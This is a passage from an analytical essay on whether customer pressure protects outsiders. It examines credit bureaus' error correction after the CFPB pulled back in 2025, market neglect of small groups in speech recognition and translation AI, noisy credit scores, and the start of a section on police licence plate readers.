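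His best evidence that it matters who bears the losses comes from cash machines. When American customers disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund them unless it could show that they were wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had less fraud, because they spent the money where it would prevent losses. A comparison of a few countries can't rule out other causes, and the European banks improved once the fraud became expensive for them.

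The British cardholders were customers who could close their accounts, but that gave them little protection while every bank treated them the same way. The owner of a website under attack has even less influence, because he is not a customer of the company that makes the software being used against him.

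## Do credit bureaus correct errors when the regulator steps back?

The three national credit bureaus in the United States, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on how people borrow and repay. Their main customers are lenders, though many landlords, insurers and employers also buy reports. Most people with a file are not customers. Some pay a bureau for credit monitoring, but cancelling the subscription doesn't remove the file, and nobody can move a file to a more careful bureau. A false debt in a credit file mainly hurts the person it describes, whereas CrowdStrike's faulty update hurt both customers and outsiders. Credit reporting is therefore a harder test of whether pressure from customers protects anyone else.

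Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, had a $240,000 student loan on her credit file that belonged to her ex-husband. The error cut her credit score by about 85 points and put at risk her plan to move with her disabled father to a more accessible home. According to ProPublica (2026), she disputed the debt four times over nearly a year, and the loan's account manager confirmed that she didn't owe the money. All three bureaus refused to remove the loan. TransUnion answered her last attempt with a postcard saying it didn't believe the letter came from her.

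The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires bureaus to investigate entries that consumers dispute. A bureau usually asks the furnisher, the lender or debt collector that supplied the entry, whether it is correct. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, complains that bureaus then defer to the furnisher "like a judge who always rules for the defendant". Furnishers are often the bureau's customers. A real investigation costs the bureau money, and the consumer it helps doesn't pay for it. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million entries. Without software, each worker would have had about half a minute per entry. TransUnion says it has since added staff, but won't say how many.

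### The good loan that nobody makes

Lenders want accurate files, but they notice some errors much more than others. In a made-up example, a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $10,000 on one that defaults. It breaks even when one borrower in 11 defaults, so it refuses anyone whose risk of default appears to be above about 9%.

If a bureau leaves a real debt out of a file, an applicant with a 15% risk of default may appear to have a 3% risk. The lender makes the loan and loses an average of $650. If the bureau adds somebody else's debt, an applicant with a 3% risk may appear to have a 15% risk. The lender refuses the loan and gives up an average profit of $670.

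The two errors cost the lender almost the same, but only a debt missing from a file leads to losses that appear in its accounts. When borrowers default, the lender can check their files and demand better data from the bureau. When it refuses someone who would have repaid, it never finds out. It could test this by lending to some people it would normally refuse, but it would have more defaults and would learn only that it was refusing too many people, not whose files were wrong.

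The false debt may cost the lender even less than $670. If the lender has a limited amount to lend, it can lend the money to the next good applicant instead. If it charges a higher interest rate instead of refusing the loan, it may profit from the error, since an extra percentage point on a $300,000 mortgage brings in almost $3,000 in the first year. Rival lenders that would otherwise offer a good borrower a lower rate may see the same false debt.

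Many mortgage lenders buy a single report that merges all three credit bureaus' files, so they don't choose a bureau for its accuracy. If they did, a bureau could win business by finding good borrowers whose records its rivals had wrong. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises the bureaus, concluded in 2017 that they "lack incentives and under-invest in accuracy". In a letter to Congress, the National Consumers League's *Urgent Need for Legislation to Address Credit Bureau Monopolies and Market Manipulation* (October 2026), consumer groups also blamed "the lack of market discipline" for the bureaus' errors.

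### How many files are wrong

The most careful measurement comes from an old study, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published in December 2012. Researchers reviewed almost 3,000 credit reports with the 1,001 people the reports described. When someone found a possible error that mattered, the researchers helped them dispute it, then checked whether the bureau changed the report and what happened to the person's credit score.

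About 26% of the participants found something to dispute, 21% got at least one report changed, and 13% had their credit score change as a result. For 5%, the score rose enough to put them in a better risk category, which could have meant a cheaper car loan. The National Consumer Law Center calculates that if the same rates hold in California today, 6 million people there have errors in their files, and 1.5 million of them have serious ones.

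These rates only approximate the rates of error. A bureau must delete an entry that the furnisher fails to confirm in time, even if the entry is true, so some of the changes may have removed accurate information. Some real errors also probably survived the disputes. The FTC reported in 2015 that 84 of 121 participants whose disputes had not fully succeeded still believed their report contained an error.

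In 2021, Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, asked almost 6,000 volunteers to check their credit reports, and 34% found at least one error. But people who already suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, so this doesn't show that credit reports have become less accurate since 2012.

### What the CFPB achieved in 2022

People who can't get a bureau to correct an error can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the bureau. The bureau has up to 60 days to give a final answer and must report the outcome. It can report relief, which almost always means a change to the file, an explanation without relief, or an administrative response, for instance because it believes an unauthorized third party sent the complaint. The relief rate is the share of complaints that a bureau reports closing with relief.

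The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) tracked complaints about errors that people had already disputed with a bureau. The share of these complaints that ended in relief fell from nearly 25% in 2019 to under 2% in 2021, as the number of complaints rose sharply. The bureaus sent most people form letters. Some said the bureau had passed the complaint to its own dispute department, and others said it suspected a credit repair company was involved, which people pay to challenge bad entries in their files. By late 2020 the bureaus were closing most complaints within a few days, too quickly to have investigated them.

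In January 2022 the CFPB accused the bureaus of failing to meet their legal obligations. Its director, Rohit Chopra, said in the CFPB's announcement that this "oligopoly has little incentive to treat consumers fairly" when reports contain errors. The bureaus soon changed their replies, with TransUnion reporting relief for most complaints in 2022 and Experian for nearly half. Complaints were still arriving in large numbers, so workload alone can't have forced the bureaus to send the earlier form letters. They also still sold mainly to lenders, so the improvement most likely came from the CFPB's criticism and the threat of enforcement.

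The CFPB's findings cast doubt on the bureaus' claim that their filters for credit repair companies caught mostly worthless complaints. If the claim were true, the complaints that got through should have succeeded more often than those reviewed after the bureaus relaxed the filters. Instead, the bureaus granted relief to 14% of the complaints that got through, compared with over 56% after the change. To make the comparison fairer, the CFPB left out form letters and counted only replies by staff who had worked in both periods. Some of the people the filters had blocked had simply copied sample letters published by the CFPB. The test isn't conclusive, because staff who knew that the regulator was watching may have become more generous towards all complaints, including false ones.

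### Three bureaus after February 2025

Russell Vought, a White House official, became the CFPB's acting director in February 2025 and quickly ordered almost all its work to stop. The agency then tried to dismiss most of its staff, froze investigations and withdrew cases. Within five months, it had dropped six lawsuits involving credit reporting law, according to Goodwin, a law firm that tracks enforcement. The law on correcting errors stayed in force, people could still sue, and the bureaus still sold mainly to lenders. These conditions are about as close as the subject comes to an experiment in which only the regulator changes.

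ProPublica compared the three bureaus using the CFPB's complaint data. The table combines its findings with the CFPB's account of 2022, which covers a narrower set of complaints.

| | Experian | TransUnion | Equifax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief reported in 2022 | Nearly half of complaints | Most complaints | Almost none, although many of its letters described corrections |
| Relief reported in 2025 | Under 1%, down from nearly 20% in 2024 | About half its earlier rate by October | No similar fall |
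| Position with the CFPB | Lawsuit filed in January 2025 and still running | Planned action never brought, another lawsuit dropped | Consent order since January 2025 |

Equifax accepted a consent order days before the change of government and paid a $15 million penalty. Under the order, a legally binding settlement, it agreed to make disputes easier to submit, to stop relying on faulty information from creditors and to stop automatically dismissing people who complained again. It had about a year to make many of the changes and must comply for five years after that.

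ProPublica found that the CFPB had also approved an action against TransUnion in July 2024 but had not brought it by the time the administration changed, and settlement talks then ended. Timing may therefore be the main reason Equifax was under a binding order and TransUnion wasn't. That makes the two companies a better comparison than if the regulator had suspected only one of them.

### Was it the regulator?

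The bureaus say that credit repair companies are flooding the system with illegitimate complaints. Goodwin reports that credit reporting complaints did rise, from about 70,000 in January 2023 to over 460,000 a month at their peak in October 2025. If most of the new complaints were illegitimate, the relief rate would fall even if the bureaus corrected every real error.

An increase in meritless complaints can't explain how far Experian's relief rate fell. Complaints about the three bureaus roughly doubled, from 2.5 million in 2024 (CFPB, 2025) to 5.1 million in 2025. If Experian's share grew in proportion and every additional complaint was meritless, its relief rate would have fallen from nearly 20% to about 10%. Complaints would have had to rise about twentyfold to push it below 1%.

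There are two reasons to doubt that TransUnion's rate halved because complaints doubled. First, the rate had stayed fairly steady for several years while complaints multiplied, then fell sharply in the summer of 2025. Second, Equifax's rate didn't fall in the same way, even though it probably received much the same mixture of real and worthless complaints, since the CFPB's form lets people send the same complaint to all three bureaus.

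TransUnion told ProPublica that it now sends third-party complaints with too little documentation to an internal channel. Some people whose complaints went there may have received corrections that the public figures don't include, so the true fall in corrections is probably smaller than the reported one. However, TransUnion had diverted complaints to an internal department in 2020 and 2021, and largely stopped after the CFPB objected. Its return to a similar practice in 2025 is what one would expect if the CFPB had been restraining it.

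The bureaus report their own relief, so a rate can fall because a company has changed its labels. This is the hardest objection to rule out. The labels can be misleading. In July 2022, thousands of people sent identical complaints to all three bureaus on the same day. Equifax reported relief for 0.6% of these, but 51% of its letters contained words such as "delete" or "update" that suggested a correction. If Experian started labelling its replies the same way in 2025, it may have made more corrections than its figures suggest.

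The CFPB's current leadership makes a similar argument. It said in a 2026 statement that companies had used different definitions of relief, and that the number of complaints the three bureaus closed with relief rose from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025. But complaints rose faster, so the share of received complaints closed with relief fell from about 52% to about 41%. The total also doesn't separate the bureaus. If Experian's rate was below 1%, Equifax and TransUnion must have closed nearly all of the 2.1 million.

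There is also evidence that Experian changed more than how it labeled its responses. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), which covers the period up to June 2025, found that Experian was reporting less relief and giving more administrative responses. An administrative response is unlikely to be a correction recorded under another label.

The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows the same trend for credit reporting as a whole. Between 2024 and 2025, relief fell from 52% to 40% of complaints, and administrative responses rose from 3% to 10%. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints of all kinds because they suspected fraud, and one national credit bureau returned over 90% of them. The CFPB didn't name the bureau, but Experian seems the most likely candidate. The public complaint database omits these complaints, so a relief rate calculated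 from it would overstate how often the bureau gave relief.

CFPB staff also judged that companies had generally chosen the right label in 2025. The most common mistake was to report an explanation when the person had received relief, so some of Experian's corrections may be missing from the figures. Outsiders can't tell how many, because the CFPB has not published a comparison of the three bureaus' letters for 2025 like the one it made for 2022.

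The Equifax order doesn't specifically mention complaints sent through the CFPB, which somewhat weakens the case that the regulator made the difference. But the bureaus generally treat complaints about inaccurate information as disputes, which the order does cover, so improving how Equifax handles disputes should also improve how it handles these complaints.

Experian's case is harder to interpret because the CFPB was still suing it. The agency alleges, among other things, that Experian failed to tell furnishers about disputed information in more than 2 million cases. Experian denies wrongdoing. Its relief rate also seems to have fallen before 2025, while the CFPB was still active, from nearly half of the narrower set of complaints in 2022 to nearly 20% of all complaints in 2024.

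A lawsuit about past conduct may take years to cost a company anything, whereas Equifax would immediately risk breaching its order if it returned to its old methods. Experian also argued in a public letter in July 2025 that it shouldn't have to respond to individual CFPB complaints. A company with this view has more reason to act on it when the agency has stopped most of its work.

The weaker regulator is therefore the best explanation for why two bureaus reported much less relief and the third didn't. Three companies are too few to be sure, and part of the fall in reported relief probably comes from labeling and rerouting. Market pressure doesn't easily explain the difference, since all three sell similar reports to similar customers. If lenders had cared enough about these corrections, Experian and TransUnion would have had a commercial reason to keep making them.

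Liability didn't make up for the reduced oversight either, although people could sue throughout 2025. Sheppard sued all three bureaus in January 2026, and ProPublica (2026) reported that TransUnion settled with her shortly after the outlet's first article appeared. Few people with errors in their files will have both a lawyer and national news coverage. The National Consumer Law Center adds that bureaus have often persuaded courts that they don't have to resolve "legal" disputes, which now include disputes over some debts run up by identity thieves.

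More relief doesn't always make files more accurate. In 2022 one person asked the bureaus to remove addresses that weren't theirs, and Equifax reportedly deleted the correct address and kept a wrong one. A bureau under pressure may also delete records of real debts because that is cheaper than investigating, and lenders then make more bad loans. The 2025 figures are good evidence that oversight changes how bureaus treat the people in their files. To learn whether it makes the files more accurate, someone would have to repeat the FTC's study under both a strong and a weak regulator.

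### What an election can undo

Congress created the CFPB after the 2008 financial crisis, and a change of president stopped most of its work even though the law on correcting errors stayed the same. This is a serious objection to relying on oversight. Lenders have a reason to complain about missing debts whoever is president, and where the same errors harm both customers and outsiders, pressure from customers is more durable than pressure from a regulator.

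The industry also gained influence over the agency, as critics of regulation would predict. In early 2026, a week after receiving a letter from the credit bureaus' lobbying group, the CFPB added three notices that people must click through before they can complain. According to the notices, a company may ignore people who haven't first disputed the error with the credit bureau. A senior CFPB lawyer who helped lead the retreat from enforcement had represented Experian for years, although she has withdrawn from the case against it.

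The CFPB made further changes to its complaint portal on 24 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026). It now asks people who create an online account to verify both an email address and a mobile phone number, and it has given companies clearer definitions of relief. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* calls the changes deliberate barriers to complaining. The clearer definitions should make the three bureaus easier to compare, but they will make later figures harder to compare with those for 2025.

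Outsiders will also have less to examine. In August 2026, the CFPB said it would stop publishing people's own accounts of what went wrong because they give only one side (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Researchers used these accounts to judge whether complaints were genuine, a point on which credit bureaus and their critics disagree.

Other authorities can replace some of this oversight. The FTC can sue the bureaus but has no power to inspect them routinely. In 2015 a group of 31 states won reforms from all three bureaus. The National Consumer Law Center wants California to register and examine them. The CFPB may resist, since it declared in October 2025 that federal law generally overrides state laws on broad areas of credit reporting. The Center replies that the federal act doesn't deal with supervision, so it shouldn't prevent a state from supervising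 the bureaus.

Binding orders may outlast the officials who negotiate them. Equifax's relief rate held up through the first year of an administration that had little interest in enforcing such orders, and its obligations under its order should run until about 2031. But the CFPB can release a company early, as it did when it ended an agreement meant to make TransUnion place and remove credit freezes promptly.

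## Do markets serve small user groups?

Someone with an uncommon accent who subscribes to a dictation app is a paying customer, unlike most people with a credit file, who don't pay the bureau that keeps it. But users with that accent may be too few to affect the developer's revenue much.

### Fixed costs and the size of the group

The economist Joel Waldfogel argued in a 2007 book that what people can buy depends on how many others want it, as well as on their own preferences. He was disputing a common belief, quoted in The Objective Standard's *The Tyranny of the Market, by Joel Waldfogel*, that "what's available to me in markets depends only on my preferences". According to Knowledge at Wharton, he argued that other people's demand matters when production has high fixed costs, which a firm pays however many people buy, and groups of consumers want different things. Firms can then afford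 to make only what large groups want.

In an invented example, a speech recogniser earns $20 a year from each user. It handles one accent so badly that 10% of users with that accent leave. Fixing this costs $3 million, and the fix lasts a year, until a new model replaces the old one.

| | 1 million users with the accent | 10 million users with the accent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from the group | $20 million | $200 million |
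| Revenue the fault drives away | $2 million | $20 million |
| Cost of the repair | $3 million | $3 million |
| Does the repair pay? | No | Yes |

The fault harms each user equally in both columns, but the developer repairs it only if the group has more than 1.5 million members. If the fault wastes $10 worth of each person's time a year, the smaller group loses $10 million, over three times the cost of the repair. Most of that loss falls on the 900,000 people who put up with the fault and keep paying, so it doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. The developer could recover the cost of the repair by selling the group a corrected version for $4 extra, if at least 750,000 of them bought it. But customers may resent being charged more because of how they speak.

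*Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) found that places in the United States with more black residents had more radio stations aimed at black listeners, while a larger white population had no effect on the number of these stations or possibly reduced it.

Even a planner who cared equally about everyone would provide fewer radio stations for small groups, because each station would benefit fewer people. In *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2016) therefore estimated that a planner would choose the stations that actually existed only if they valued a white listener's benefit two to three times as highly as a black listener's. But advertisers pay for commercial radio, so some of the difference may reflect how much they would spend to reach each audience.

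Critics thought Waldfogel had judged markets too harshly. Wright (2007), in *Glen Whitman on Waldfogel's Tyranny of the Market*, relays Whitman's charge that Waldfogel committed the "Nirvana fallacy", condemning a real institution for falling short of an ideal that no alternative would reach. A government would also have to pay the fixed costs. *Waldfogel's "Tyranny of the Market"* (2007) adds that majority rule makes the minority pay, through taxes, for things it doesn't want, whereas a market only leaves it without the things it does want. That defence is weaker for the speech recogniser, since the 900,000 who stay pay the full price for a worse product.

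### When leaving makes the product worse

When a machine learning model serves a small group badly, losing users from that group can worsen the problem instead of alerting the firm to it, as Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) showed in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Developers usually train a model to minimize its average error. A small group contributes little to that average, so the model can do badly on the group and still score well. The group's members then leave faster than other users, the developer retrains the model on data from those who remain, and the group's error rises again.

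The number of users in group k changes from round t to the next according to this rule:

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ(t)) + bₖ

Here λ is the number of users, R is the group's average error, ν is the fraction of users who stay at that level of error, and b is the number of newcomers. The group's share of all users then becomes its share of the next round's training data.

Suppose a service starts with 8,000 majority users and 2,000 minority users, and 800 majority users and 200 minority users join in each round. The fraction of each group that leaves equals the group's error rate, which is half the other group's share of the data. A group that supplies 20% of the data therefore has an error rate of 40%.

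| Round | Majority users | Minority users | Minority share of data | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| 1 | 8,000 | 1,400 | 14.9% | 7.4% | 42.6% |
| 2 | 8,204 | 1,004 | 10.9% | 5.5% | 44.5% |
| 3 | 8,557 | 757 | 8.1% | 4.1% | 45.9% |

The minority shrinks by more than 60% in three rounds, even though it always makes up a fifth of the newcomers. Meanwhile the service's average error falls from 16% to about 7.5%, so a developer who watched only the average would think the product was improving.

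This can happen even when groups start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of the same size that a model served equally well. Chance eventually gave one group slightly more data, and retraining then favoured that group. In most runs, the model's accuracy for the other group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

The researchers also ran an experiment with people. They trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, mixing African-American English and standard American English in five different proportions. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with a system's help. The workers then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers fed 1,000 people's answers into the update rule to estimate what would happen over time. Nobody left a service, and the workers typed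 tweets they had been given, whatever their own dialect. The experiment therefore supports the link between error and dissatisfaction better than it supports the predicted decline.

The remedy that Hashimoto and colleagues propose is to minimise the error of the worst-served group instead of the average. A developer often doesn't know who belongs to which group, so their method gives extra weight to any example with a large error. It picks a cut-off η and minimises the average of

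(error − η)²

counting only errors above η. If η is 1, errors of 0.5, 2 and 4 count as 0, 1 and 9, so training concentrates on the last. The developer needs only a guess at the size of the smallest group it wants to protect. In the autocomplete study, the method raised the median satisfaction of the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and its retention from 70% to 85%. The other group's satisfaction and retention fell slightly.

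A developer might still lose money by adopting the method. If the minority made up a tenth of users, a fall of 1.7 percentage points in the majority's retention would cancel out the minority's 15-point gain. The method also treats faulty data like a neglected group, because both produce large errors. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using it for loans or criminal justice.

Later research has found that fairness in each round of decisions doesn't guarantee fairness over time. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) reviews studies in which round-by-round fairness rules failed in the long run or even harmed the disadvantaged group. For example, a lender may meet a quota by approving people who then default, which damages their credit records. In Jabbari and Wang's simplified model, however, a decision-maker that invests in the weaker group can eliminate the long-run gap with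 little loss to itself (*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, 2026).

People may also stay with a service that treats them badly. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) found that minority drivers on an online platform were more likely than others to keep using it, and that new minority drivers were no more likely to quit than other new drivers. The study concerns discrimination by people, not errors by a model, but it casts doubt on the assumption that badly served groups leave. If they stay, they keep supplying data and the spiral doesn't start, but the developer also keeps the revenue they bring in.

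### Thin credit files

Giving a group more weight in training helps only if the data contain enough information about its members. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied American mortgage applicants whose records often contain too little. Many have thin files, with few past loans or only a short credit history. They are would-be customers, but the lender can learn little from their records about whether they will repay.

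Blattner and Nelson linked TransUnion's records on 50 million anonymised people to marketing and property data to test how well a widely used credit score predicted default, including among applicants whom lenders had refused. A refused mortgage has no repayment record, so they checked whether the applicant fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, in the next two years.

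They then measured how often the score ranks a person who will default as riskier than a person who won't. A random score would do this half the time, and a perfect score would always do it. This rate was 7% lower for ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. Using a separate statistical model of lending, they estimated that the random error in minority applicants' scores was typically 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores.

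Random error, or noise, is harder to correct than bias. If a model scored every member of a group 30 points too low, the lender could add 30 points to each score. A noisy model scores some people too high and others too low, so adding points wouldn't help the lender identify safe applicants. To test whether a better model would help, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. They tried building a separate model for each group, and giving minority applicants as much weight in training as everyone else. Neither change reduced the gap noticeably.

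The data mattered much more. About half the gap arose because disadvantaged applicants more often had short credit histories, past defaults or only one type of loan. Most of the rest came from people with no recorded default, perhaps because their incomes were less stable and a first default was harder to predict.

Noise in credit scores can shut out good borrowers even when a lender applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 9%. The average risk in a group is 12%, but one member has a score that indicates a 3% risk. If the lender gives the score 80% of the weight and the group average 20%, it estimates a risk of 4.8% and approves the loan. If the score is so noisy that the lender gives it only 30% of the weight, the estimate is 9.3% and the lender refuses. The applicant then cannot build the record that would have made the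 next score more precise.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would reduce the gap in mortgage approvals by about half. Lenders would profit from some of the extra loans, so they have a reason to want better data. The study also contains some evidence that oversight changes lending. Banks lent more just before regulators examined them under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to serve their whole local community.

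### Accents and languages in current AI

Such gaps remain in speech recognition, where progress in AI should have closed them if progress alone were enough. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared errors per 100 words for a standard accent, usually mainstream American, with those for the accent the recognisers handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 errors for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented readings of *The Little Prince*.

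The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest models. New models sometimes made many more errors than old ones. MMS, which Meta designed to cover over 1,000 languages, made 65 more errors per 100 words than an earlier OpenAI model when people with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, read one list of sentences. Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers choose. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations that developers reported for these models took accents into account, so a developer could easily miss a decline in accuracy for some accents.

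With 16 models, a trend has to be fairly strong to count as significant, so some of the other gaps may have narrowed too. The developers also gave most of these models away, so they had few sales to lose. Commercial products are a better test of market pressure. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four companies' speech recognisers on speakers from the US Pacific Northwest. The table gives the recognisers' error rates.

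| | White | African American | Chicano | Yakama (Native American) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

Amazon's speech recogniser was more accurate for every minority group than the other three companies' recognisers were for white speakers. A customer from one of these groups could therefore gain a lot by switching, if she could find out which product worked best for her and chose it herself. When a bank or a hospital picks the recogniser, its callers cannot switch.

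The average gap in error rates between black and white speakers was 5 percentage points. *TRIDENT* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues that found a gap of 16 points across five commercial systems, with error rates of 35% for black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The companies may have improved their systems, but the two studies used different recordings, so the comparison is only suggestive. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that error rates were still 1.5 to 2 times as high for people who speak English as a second language as for native speakers, and attributed this more to training data than to the design of the recognisers.

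Language models have made clearer progress. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) asked 53 models to translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived, from 0 to 1. German averaged 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. The average for languages with little data rose from 0.33 for the earliest models (May 2024) to 0.51 for the latest (June 2026). The average for major languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85, so the gap shrank by almost a third. The best recent models scored about 0.74 in the languages with little data. The researchers work for RWS, which sells language services to AI developers and would benefit from concern about such gaps, but they found that the gap is shrinking.

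Speakers of small languages may pay more for these worse results. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text, and their software splits some languages into many more tokens than others. Burkert and colleagues found that a job in Khmer, the language of Cambodia, can cost about six times as much with one developer's system as with another's because of token counts alone. The models that translated best also tended to cost the most to run.

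Weak language skills can make a model unsafe, for instance if it mistranslates a dose of medicine or fails to recognise a threat. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested several models on seven tasks in 14 African languages, and every model did better in English. The tests measured ability, so they don't show how often a model gives dangerous answers in Wolof or Yoruba.

### Do sales explain the gaps?

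If Waldfogel is right, developers will serve a language better when it has more paying users. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between a language's translation scores and its share of the text on the web. This doesn't show whether sales are the cause, because people who write a lot online also tend to have the money to buy software, and plentiful text makes a language cheaper to serve as well as more profitable.

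Languages that break the pattern are more informative:

- Korean has less text on the web than Czech or Indonesian, but Burkert and colleagues count it among the best-supported languages because the leading developers have invested in it specially. South Korea is a rich market, so this fits the sales explanation.
- Tagalog has about 80 million speakers and little support. Much of the Philippine internet is in English, which leaves developers with less Tagalog text to train on. It may also mean that they can sell to many Filipinos without improving their Tagalog.
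- Maltese has very little text on the web and only about half a million speakers, yet it scored around 0.74. As an official language of the European Union, it has a large supply of professionally translated documents. Public institutions paid for those, so sales of AI products don't explain its success.

*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted the models for each of 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained only about 30% of the variation in the number of models. A language with ten times as many speakers had, on average, about twice as many models. Breton, with around 200,000 speakers in France, had as many as Igbo, with about 31 million, mostly in Nigeria. Many of the languages with unusually many models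 for their number of speakers were European ones with public support. Personal enthusiasm also plays a part, since Microsoft offered translation into Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, before it offered Somali or Igbo.

The number of speakers is a poor measure of potential sales because it ignores income, and sharing a free model is different from selling a product. The results therefore count against a simple rule that bigger groups get better service, but they are compatible with developers pursuing profit.

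Developers do seem to lose some users through poor service. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), by Misra, Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft, estimated how many people used AI in 147 economies. In countries whose main language has little data, about 10% of working-age people did. After allowing for income, internet access, electricity and age, the estimated shortfall due to language was 2.1 percentage points, or about a fifth of current use, with a plausible range of 4% to 38%. The study found no significant change in the shortfall between 2024 and 2025.

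They sort countries roughly. They class Nigeria as a high-resource country, apparently because its official language is English, and Indonesia as a low-resource one, although they list Indonesian among the languages with a moderate amount of data. If the estimate is about right, a country with 10 million working-age people is missing 210,000 AI users. At $20 a year each, these users would bring in $4.2 million, enough to justify the hypothetical $3 million repair. In a country half that size, the total would be $2.1 million, which is not enough. Many of these users would bring in much less than $20 because they would use a free version.

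### Cheaper repairs and specialist firms

Optimists reply that technology can make small groups worth serving. Waldfogel partly agreed. According to The Objective Standard, he thought that trade, internet shopping and satellite television could help people with unusual tastes by joining many small local markets into a large one. A more optimistic reviewer on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in a post also called *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), would have begun with satellite radio, which the book mentions only on page 120.

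General-purpose AI models could have a similar effect by lowering fixed costs. When one model is trained on hundreds of languages, what it learns from English can improve its Fijian. If this cut the cost of the repair in the earlier example from $3 million to $300,000, the smallest group worth serving would shrink from 1.5 million users to 150,000.

The translation results support this argument, because translation improved quickly for languages with little data while developers were building models mainly for other purposes. Occhini and colleagues warn that inequality between languages is growing, because English gained up to 50,000 new models in a year while the languages at the bottom gained about four each. But if one general model can serve hundreds of languages, the gap in quality can narrow even as the gap in the number of models widens. The speech results are less encouraging, since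 developers built larger recognisers for more languages without reliably improving them for minority accents.

Competition among general models may not give small groups much choice. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 79.4 out of 100 on languages with little data, and the next best model tested scored 64.4. Speakers of those languages could switch to Gemini, but if Google then neglected them, they would have no comparable alternative.

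A specialist firm could instead adapt an existing model for one group. *TRIDENT* describes work on Jamaican Patois, for which OpenAI's large Whisper model had an error rate of 89%. Researchers trained a smaller version of Whisper further on about 43 hours of Patois recordings and cut the error rate to 30%. By their formula, doubling either the amount of recordings or the size of the model would reduce the remaining error by about a sixth. Recording another 43 hours of speech is probably much cheaper than building a model twice as large. So a specialist could enter this market at modest cost, although a 30% error rate is still too high for emergency calls, the intended use in *TRIDENT*.

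*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models the case for specialists in response to Hashimoto and colleagues. In the model, users move towards the service that makes the fewest errors for them, and each service retrains on the users it has. Total error never rises under these rules, and services come to specialise in different groups. In a simulation of 50 groups, adding more services reduced total error further but left some groups worse off.

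A small group can still be stuck with a service that suits it poorly. Suppose two services each choose a single setting, and a user's error is the square of the distance between that setting and the one she wants. Two groups, each with 45% of users, want settings of 0 and 1, and the remaining 10% want 5. The best arrangement is for one service to choose 0.5 and serve both large groups, while the other chooses 5. But the services may settle at 0 and about 1.7, with the small group sharing the second service with one of the large ones. The small group's error is then about 10.7 instead of zero, and total error is almost six times as high as under the best arrangement. No group would gain by switching, and neither service could reduce its own users' average error by changing its setting. A third service could choose 5 and serve the small group perfectly, but only if 10% of the market would cover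 the fixed cost of building it. Dean and colleagues leave this cost out of their model.

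## Do police buyers punish vendors for errors that fall on the public?

A driver stopped by police because a camera wrongly flagged the car cannot cancel the service, as a user could cancel a dictation app that misunderstood their accent. The police chose the camera, and the driver helped to pay for it only through taxes. But the driver can vote, and elected officials control the police budget. Police technology is therefore a test of whether voters can make a buyer care about people who are not the vendor's customers.

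### How a vendor wins the contract

A licence plate reader photographs passing cars, turns each plate into text and compares it with a "hot list" of plates the police are looking for. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that sells these readers, says over 5,000 communities use its products.

Large public purchases usually need competing bids and a vote by elected officials. Police can get surveillance tools without either if the contract is small, the vendor offers a free trial, or a donor or a grant pays. EFF, a digital rights group, says that until 2025 officials mostly treated these purchases as routine administration and left them to police departments.

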